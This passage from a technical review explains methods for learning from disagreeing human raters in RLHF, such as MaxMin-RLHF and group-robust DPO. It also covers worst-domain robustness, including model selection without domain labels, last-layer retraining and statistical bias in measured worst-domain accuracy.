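Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. If raters disagree about an answer, the distribution should be wide. They measure hidden context with $r^2$, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. A lower $r^2$ indicates more hidden context. In a public dataset of chatbot conversations, half of the choices concerned helpfulness and half concerned harmlessness. One version of the method gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both together. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53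 and 0.41. The mixture has the lowest value in both versions, but 0.53 is the value for the mixture in the first and for harmlessness alone in the second, so a developer with only the pooled data would have no clear threshold for identifying a mixture.

The distribution can also guide the choice of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution, so an answer had to do well under nearly every hidden context to score highly. On prompts designed to make chatbots give harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The second version did so 32.1% of the time when answers were scored by the mean of the distribution, but 13.4% of the time with the cautious score, so the improvement came from the cautious score. With that score, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2%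 for the ordinary model.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues try to recover the groups. Their method needs to know which choices came from the same rater, but not which group the rater belongs to. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Expectation-maximisation (EM) then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
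2. Refit each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.

If the first model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the products are 0.34 and 0.14, so the algorithm assigns the rater to the first. Once the assignments stop changing, reinforcement learning trains a single language model. At each iteration, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

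In the example with answers A and B, suppose each group gives its favourite answer a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy gives each answer half of the time, regardless of the groups' sizes.

This result depends on the constant added to each group's rewards. The Bradley–Terry model determines only differences in reward, so adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards fits its choices equally well. The minority's expected reward is then never below the majority's, and the best policy always answers A. Comparing regrets removes this problem, because a group's regret is its best possible reward minus the reward it gets, so the constant cancels out.

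In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, the majority group (80%) preferred positive reviews and the minority group (20%) preferred short ones. A single reward model did not account for length, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the test did not require a compromise.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Each of three datasets combined two groups of 30 raters. EM had put every rater in the right group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model. The table shows the trained model's win rate, in per cent, for the group with the lower rate.

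| Dataset | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| Third | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The groups were equally large when EM inferred them, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. The gains over it are 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points, all smaller than the standard error of a win rate from 50 prompts, which is about 7 points. So the evidence that EM can separate distinct simulated raters is stronger than the evidence that the final model serves the worse-off group better.

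Small groups are harder to serve. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with different proportions and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% before the two groups did about equally well. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward only to that group's choices, and the error bound roughly doubles when there are a quarter as many choices. Their method learns a common set of features from everybody and fits only the weights on those features to each group, which raised win rates by up to 20%. They assume in their analysis that the groups are known, and suggest using EM when they are not.

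### Methods that use known groups

A developer who has group labels does not need to infer the groups. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) is the DPO counterpart of labelled group DRO. As *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it, the method computes a DPO loss on each group's dataset and minimises the weighted sum of these losses under the worst-case weights.

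Known groups also make it possible to learn from a single comparison per rater. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), each user's recorded context shows which groups they belong to, and the groups may overlap. A test used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. It measured distortion, which is the best achievable benefit divided by the benefit achieved, so 1 is ideal. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that did not use the groups.

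### What a few choices per rater can reveal

If each rater makes only one choice and nobody records the groups, we cannot tell from the data whether any groups exist. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for a single question and shows what extra information would help. The table lists three possible explanations for why 70% of choices are for A. In each case, two different raters disagree 42% of the time.

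| Explanation | One rater, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A with probability 70% | 42% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference and pick at random | 30% |

Asking the same rater twice measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Letting raters answer "no preference" identifies the share of raters who have none. The calculation assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's views, so raters who remember their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data.

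Methods like MaxMin-RLHF instead use each rater's choices on different questions. Suppose 10% of raters belong to a minority, the two groups prefer opposite answers on some questions, and each rater follows the group's preference 85% of the time. Even if the developer already knows both groups' preferences, assigning each rater to the better-fitting group produces these errors:

| Choices on questions where the groups differ | Raters assigned wrongly | Majority raters in the inferred minority |
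|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 61% |
| 3 | 6% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 5% |

If the groups differ on only one question in five, nine informative choices require 45 comparisons per rater. Accounting for group sizes would reduce total errors but assign more minority raters to the majority. EM has to learn the groups' preferences at the same time.

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses users of several types who each make a few choices according to a Bradley–Terry model. Its algorithm approximately recovers the types, and the estimated preferences stay close to the true ones even when a few users are in the wrong cluster.

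### Preference learning without group labels in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent theory concerns what to ask raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that choices between two answers are sometimes not enough to separate unrecorded groups, and that three-way feedback may be needed. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a precise version for probit models, in which people's scores for the answers follow a joint normal distribution. That distribution can be determined from choices of the best of three answers, but not from choices between two.

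Asking a user to compare the same pair several times can also recover some information about how strongly they feel. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies such repeated comparisons on a single task, under a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 70% of users choose A 75% of the time, and 30% choose B 98% of the time. A wins 53% of all choices, but the implied difference in benefit is 1.1 in favour of A for the first group and 3.9 in favour of B for the second, so B is better on average by 0.4. This assumes that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences, although some may just be more careful.

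When the groups are unknown, a method can instead try only to reproduce the raters' disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a set of reward functions in which the share preferring each answer in a pair matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the running example, about 70% of the functions should prefer A. An approximate match with error $\varepsilon$ requires a number of functions proportional to only $1/\varepsilon$, but finding an exact match is computationally hard. Because the method matches each pair separately, the individual functions need not correspond to real groups.

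*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies DRO directly, taking the worst case over all distributions of prompts within a given total variation distance of the training data. This method needs no groups, but it protects only against a change in prompts. If the same proportions of raters disagree on every prompt, reweighting the prompts does not help the minority.

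Inferring the groups still takes a lot of computation and is hard to test. EM-DPO combines EM with DPO and trains a separate language model for each inferred type of rater. In *BA-DPO*'s (2026) comparison, four rounds of EM-DPO with three types took five times as many training steps as any other method, so the test used only a half-billion-parameter model. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) sets up its test with 60 simulated raters in three equal groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers and follow that preference 80% or 85% of the time. Real raters may not form such distinct groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an inferred component can predict choices well without corresponding to a stable value or social group. It recommends checking whether the component reappears in resampled data and predicts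 answers to new questions, and asking people whether the component has been interpreted correctly.

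## Choosing a model without domain labels, and what a few labels add

Most of the methods described so far train without domain labels, but the developer must still choose settings, such as $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ in DORO or the number of epochs before misclassified examples are collected in JTT, and decide which epoch's model to keep. Researchers usually train many candidates and keep the one with the highest worst-domain accuracy on validation data with domain labels. A developer without such labels can train the same candidates but may be unable to tell which one is good, and so may not match the published scores.

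Zhai and colleagues measured this drop in worst-domain accuracy on CelebA. They trained models with five methods and chose the epoch by four rules. The first rule was to take the epoch with the highest worst-domain validation accuracy, which requires domain labels. The other three rules, which need no domain labels, were to take the epoch with the highest average accuracy, the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO risk. The table gives worst-domain test accuracy in per cent over the sixteen CelebA domains.

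| Training method | With domain labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest DORO risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Chi-square DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Chi-square DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

Choosing models without domain labels lowers CVaR-DORO's score by 27 to 32 points and ERM's by only 8 to 9. ERM has the highest score under all three label-free rules, although its lead over CVaR-DORO under the first is well within the margin of error. The CVaR-DORO models chosen without labels have an average accuracy of about 95.6%, almost the same as ERM's, while those chosen with labels have 92.9%. The label-free rules seem to pick the epochs at which the CVaR-DORO model behaves most like one trained with ERM.

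The true drop in accuracy is probably larger, because these rules were used only to choose the epoch, and the values of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ for CVaR-DORO came from the earlier search with domain labels. The choice of $\alpha$ can matter a great deal. With domain labels to choose the epoch, plain CVaR reached 66.4% at $\alpha=0.1$ but only 49.9% at $\alpha=0.2$, the value in the table.

### Why the lowest CVaR can pick the wrong model

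CVaR is an upper bound on $R_{\max}$, but a model with a lower CVaR can still have a higher $R_{\max}$. Suppose two of ten people belong to a minority domain, and $\alpha=0.2$. Model E has a loss of 1.5 on both minority members and 0.1 on everyone else. Model F has a loss of 0.5 on both minority members, 2.0 on two majority members and 0.1 on the other six.

| Model | Average loss | CVaR | $R_{\max}$ |
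|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.38 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| F | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.58 |

E has a lower average loss and a lower CVaR than F, although its worst-domain risk is more than twice as high. F's highest losses fall on two members of a large domain, where six low losses offset them. Choosing by the zero-one version of CVaR would not help either, because Hu and colleagues' theorem implies that it ranks models by average accuracy.

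Zhai and colleagues conclude that no label-free rule can be provably better than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy. If the domains are random halves of the population, for example, $R_{\max}$ equals the average risk, so no rule can beat minimising the average risk. Real domains are rarely random, so average accuracy may still be a poor rule for them, but a better rule needs some assumption about the domains.

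### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

One such assumption is that the worst domain lies within a class on which the model does badly. The developer can then choose the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the class it classifies least accurately. This requires only class labels. The benchmark study *Change is Hard* trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. It found this rule surprisingly effective when no domain labels were available.

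The group proportions in CelebA help explain why. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images but 5.7% of the images of blond people. If accuracy on blond men falls by ten points, average accuracy falls by less than 0.1 points, but accuracy on the blond class falls by almost 0.6, nearly seven times as much. However, a fall of 0.6 points among blond women would lower blond-class accuracy by about the same amount.

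Waterbirds makes it unusually easy to choose a model without domain labels. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) reports that the complete dataset has 2,663 waterbirds, 831 of them on land. Only 56 of the 831 are in the training set, so the other 775 make up about half of the waterbirds in the validation and test sets. Waterbirds on land therefore account for about half of the accuracy on the waterbird class during validation, compared with about 5% in a random sample of the training population. A developer who did not know that the background mattered would not have such a validation set.

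*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* allows a more direct check of the rule because it reports results both for models chosen by worst-class accuracy and for models chosen by worst-domain accuracy. The next table shows these results for two clinical datasets, on which the same researchers ran every method. Each cell gives worst-domain accuracy in per cent, first for the model chosen without validation domain labels and then for the model chosen with them.

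| Method | Heart patients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.3 / 93.3 | 72.1 / 72.1 |
| CVaR | 88.7 / 88.9 | 38.3 / 76.2 |
| JTT | 67.2 / 90.2 | 72.1 / 71.9 |
| AFR | 52.7 / 87.6 | 74.2 / 75.3 |
| Rank-constrained | 94.2 / 95.0 | 78.2 / 79.0 |

Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy worked almost as well as using domain labels in some cases and much worse in others. AFR lost 35 points on the heart-patient data, and CVaR lost 38 on the intensive-care data. On CelebA, JTT reached 48.3% without labels, compared with 81.1% with labels in Liu and colleagues' original experiment, though different researchers ran the two experiments.

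The rank-constrained method loses little without domain labels, at most 2.2 points on any of the seven datasets. One likely reason is that validation only has to choose from a narrow range of settings, because the number of directions the correction may use must account for 50% to 90% of the variation among the weighted examples. Retraining the classifier with balanced classes, a simple baseline, is similarly stable. It gave 69.6% on CelebA without domain labels and 70.4% with them, well above ERM's 57.6%.

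### When the labels cover only some domains

The same study also tested an intermediate case, in which the validation data record only one of the attributes that define the test domains. For the heart patients, validation used only age groups, and the test used combinations of age and sex. CVaR had a worst-domain accuracy of 47.5%, far below the 88.7% it reached with worst-class selection and no domain labels. Learning from Failure fell from 91.3% to 39.7%. ERM fell only from 93.3% to 91.1%, so the choice of test domains alone is unlikely to explain these drops. JTT rose from 67.2% to 86.4%.

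Choosing a model with partial labels can therefore be worse than choosing one with none, because the model that does best on the known domains may do badly on their intersections, while worst-class accuracy at least covers every example in each class. The rank-constrained method reached 92.6% in this test. It had the highest worst-domain accuracy in six of the nine partial-label comparisons, but not on chest X-rays.

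### Labels for choosing or for training

Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, argue that domain labels matter much more for choosing a model than for training it. In their experiments, simple balancing did about as well as more complex methods. It subsamples or reweights the data so that each class or domain counts equally, and has no additional settings to tune.

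The next table shows each method's worst-domain accuracy, in per cent, and how it uses domain labels. The figures for the rank-constrained method come from its own paper. The others come from a comparison in *ProME*, which took all its baseline figures from earlier publications.

| Method | Use of domain labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
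| Rank-constrained | None | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 |
| JTT | Choosing the model | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | Fitting the last layer and choosing | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | Fitting the last layer and choosing | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Balanced sampling | Training and choosing | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

The two methods that use no domain labels perform close to group DRO on most of these datasets. Both assume that an ordinary network's errors indicate the domains, an assumption that suits these benchmarks.

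Scores for the same method can differ greatly between papers. GSR, the influence-based reweighting method described earlier, scores 92.9% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA in ProME's table. In the rank-constrained study it scores 70.9% and 39.6%, even though it had labelled validation examples there too. That study chose settings by worst-class accuracy, which may partly explain the difference.

### Refitting the last layer

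Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, is the simplest way to use validation labels for more than choosing a model. The developer trains a network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on held-out data in which every domain has the same total weight. The method assumes that the network's features already describe the bird well enough and that only the last layer relies too much on the background. Fitting this layer takes far fewer examples than training the network.

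*ProME* combines this repair with environments inferred during training. After a few epochs of ordinary training, it computes each example's cosine similarity to the average representation of its own class and subtracts the similarity to the other class. Examples whose difference is at or below the median form one environment, and the rest form the other. Training then continues with the IRM penalty and a penalty on the variance of the two environments' risks. Afterwards, ProME refits the last layer of several saved networks on validation data with domain labels, and keeps the network and layer with the highest worst-domain validation accuracy.

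The variance penalty is justified because the mean risk of the two environments plus the standard deviation equals the higher risk. For example, risks of 0.2 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Lowering the mean and the variance therefore lowers the worst environment's risk. ProME's bound on a real domain's risk also adds the total variation distance between that domain and its closest environment. The bound is almost useless on Waterbirds, because the 56 waterbirds on land make up at most 2.3% of an environment that contains half the training images, so their distance from it is at least 0.97.

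The median split also limits how far the environments can concentrate the minority. If 5% of the training images are mismatched, even a perfect ranking gives a low-similarity half with only 10% mismatches. ProME reports 68%, but that figure appears to describe a displayed set of test images, where mismatches are much more common.

The final accuracy on Waterbirds depends mostly on the repair, which raised the worst-domain accuracies of four variants of the method from 69.0–81.2% to 90.3–91.6%. Removing the two penalties lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 73.0% before the repair, but the repaired models reached 90.3% with the penalties and 90.7% without. The 8.6-point advantage over last-layer retraining on CivilComments is more impressive, but the comparison uses published results from different experimental set-ups.

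ProME fits each last layer on the full validation set and then ranks the repaired networks by accuracy on the same set, so the ranking may favour networks whose new layer overfits. The test scores remain valid because they use separate data. On CelebA, choosing among several repaired networks gave 89.3%, compared with 86.9% for a single saved network.

The source of the labelled examples also matters. With the same ProME network on Waterbirds, a last layer fitted on the labelled training set reached a worst-domain accuracy of 73.8%, and one fitted on the validation set reached 92.5%. On CelebA the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. ProME attributes the difference to the smallest training domain, which has far fewer images in Waterbirds than in CelebA. Another possible reason is that the network had already learned from the training images, so its features for them may not resemble its features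 for new images.

### Learning the attribute from a few labels

A few labels can also help to label the rest of the data. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier on a small labelled set to predict the attribute, such as the background or gender. For every training example, it gives a probability for each attribute value. The class label is known, so these are also the probabilities of the domains within that class. If $Q_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to domain $g$, their method minimises the largest value over $g$ of

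$$\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;z_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}.$$

The second term gives extra weight to small domains, on which a model is more likely to overfit, and $C$ is a setting.

Suppose three images of landbirds have losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The first bird is clearly on water, the third is clearly on land, and the second is on a shore, with a 60% probability of being labelled as water. The estimated loss for landbirds on water is (2.0 + 0.6 × 1.0)/1.6 = 1.63, and for landbirds on land it is (0.4 × 1.0 + 0.5)/1.4 = 0.64. Assigning the second image entirely to water would give 1.5 and 0.5.

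The next table shows worst-domain accuracy, in per cent, when all, 10% or 5% of the validation set has domain labels. SSA is an earlier method that gives each example a single guessed domain.

| Dataset and labelled share | Probabilistic domains | SSA | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all | 91.0 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, 10% | 90.3 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 89.2 | 87.1 | 76.0 |
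| CelebA, all | 90.0 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| CelebA, 10% | 90.6 | 90.0 | 81.1 |
| CelebA, 5% | 89.4 | 86.7 | 82.2 |

Ghosal and Li reached 89.4% with labels on 988 photographs, five per cent of the CelebA validation set, compared with 88.7% for group DRO with labels on 182,637 photographs. The two results are within each other's margin of error, so the reduction in labels is better established than any gain in accuracy.

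988 photographs would contain about eight blond men at the rate in the training data. Those few can be enough because the classifier only has to recognise gender, which it can learn from photographs of people with any hair colour. The rarity of a domain therefore matters less than how easy its attribute is to recognise. This approach still requires someone to know beforehand that gender is the attribute to label.

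### How precisely fifty examples measure accuracy

A few labels are less useful for measuring worst-domain accuracy than for learning the attribute. Suppose a developer has labelled 50 minority examples and a model classifies 40 of them correctly. The measured accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}=0.057,$$

or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 67% to 89%.

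Testing two models on the same examples removes some of the noise, but often not enough. If model A alone is right on six of the 50 examples and model B alone is right on three, A leads by six percentage points. The standard error of this difference is 5.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Reducing the standard error to two percentage points at 80% accuracy takes 400 minority examples. To find 400 blond men, a developer would have to label the gender in about 47,000 random photographs. The class labels already identify blond people, so labelling the gender in about 7,000 of their photographs would be enough.

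Comparing many candidates adds an upward bias to the chosen model's measured accuracy. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on the minority, and each is measured on 50 examples with independent measurement errors, the highest measurement averages about 90%. In practice, the models share validation examples, so their measurement errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. The developer still needs separate test data to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

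Test sets have the same problem. According to Mussard and colleagues, CelebA contains 1,749 blond men, of whom 1,387 are in the training set. That leaves 362 for validation and testing together. If half of them are in the test set, an accuracy of 90% on that half has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is at least as large as many of the differences between the best methods on CelebA. Retraining with new random seeds does not reveal this error, because every run uses the same test images.

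### The lowest of many measured accuracies

Worst-domain accuracy is the minimum of several measurements, which introduces a downward bias. Each measurement is too high or too low by chance, and the minimum tends to select one that is too low. In symbols, with $\hat a_k$ as the measured accuracy on domain $k$ and $a_k$ as the true one,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k \hat a_k\big]\;\le\;\min_k a_k.$$

The bias grows with the number of domains and shrinks with the number of examples in each. The table shows the average result, in per cent, when the true accuracy is 80% on every domain and the measurements are independent.

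| Number of domains | 50 examples each | 1,000 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 74 | 79 |
| 16 | 70 | 78 |
| 400 | 62 | 76 |

A gap of ten points between average and worst-domain accuracy over 16 small domains can therefore arise when no real gap exists.

The bias can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model is 80% accurate on all 16 domains, and another is 75% accurate on one domain and 95% on the rest. With 50 examples per domain, the first model's measured worst-domain accuracy averages about 70%. The second's averages about 75%, because its worst domain almost always has the lowest measured accuracy. Choosing by the measured minimum would usually favour the second model, although its true minimum is lower. One remedy is to use half the examples to find the worst domain and the other half to measure accuracy on it. This removes the downward bias, but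 it halves the data available for each step and can overstate the true minimum if the wrong domain is chosen.

Mussard and colleagues found that increasing the number of domains also changed the ranking of the methods, though simple balancing remained competitive. Their image datasets had 400 domains each, made by combining 20 classes with 20 visual styles. For tuning, they propose averaging accuracy over the $M$ domains where it is lowest, instead of using only the worst domain. They report that this improved final worst-domain accuracy when there were many domains, perhaps partly because averaging reduces the influence of a single unlucky measurement.

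### Changes within the minority domain

Even exact measurements apply only to the kind of minority examples that the test set contains. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed the split of CelebA so that no blond man in the training set wore glasses and every blond man in the test set did. All the methods tested had domain labels for training. The table compares their worst-domain accuracy, in per cent, on the original and changed splits.

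| Method | Original split | Glasses only in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4 | 72.1 |

LISA mixes pairs of training examples, and PDE starts from a small balanced training set and gradually expands it. The four existing methods lost about 29 to 35 points. The test on the new split did not include ERM, so the results do not show how much of the four methods' advantage over ERM would remain.

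On coloured digits, Jo and colleagues rotated the minority images by 90 degrees in the test set only. Group DRO's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.9%, and LISA's from 73.3% to 42.9%. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. Group DRO's accuracy seemed to rise slightly, from 90.6% to 91.7%, because the original dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. With correct labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original split, so the change of species did lower its accuracy.

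Their own method extends the ambiguity set of group DRO by letting the examples within each domain move a limited distance in the network's feature space. The limit for domain $g$ is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in that domain. On the original CelebA data, the limit for blond men is about seven times as large as for women with other hair colours, because the training set has 52 times as many of these women as blond men. During training, the method moves each example's features in the direction that raises the loss and trains the model on the moved features. The developer must still choose $\epsilon$, and validation data without blond men in glasses would give no direct evidence of how large it should be.
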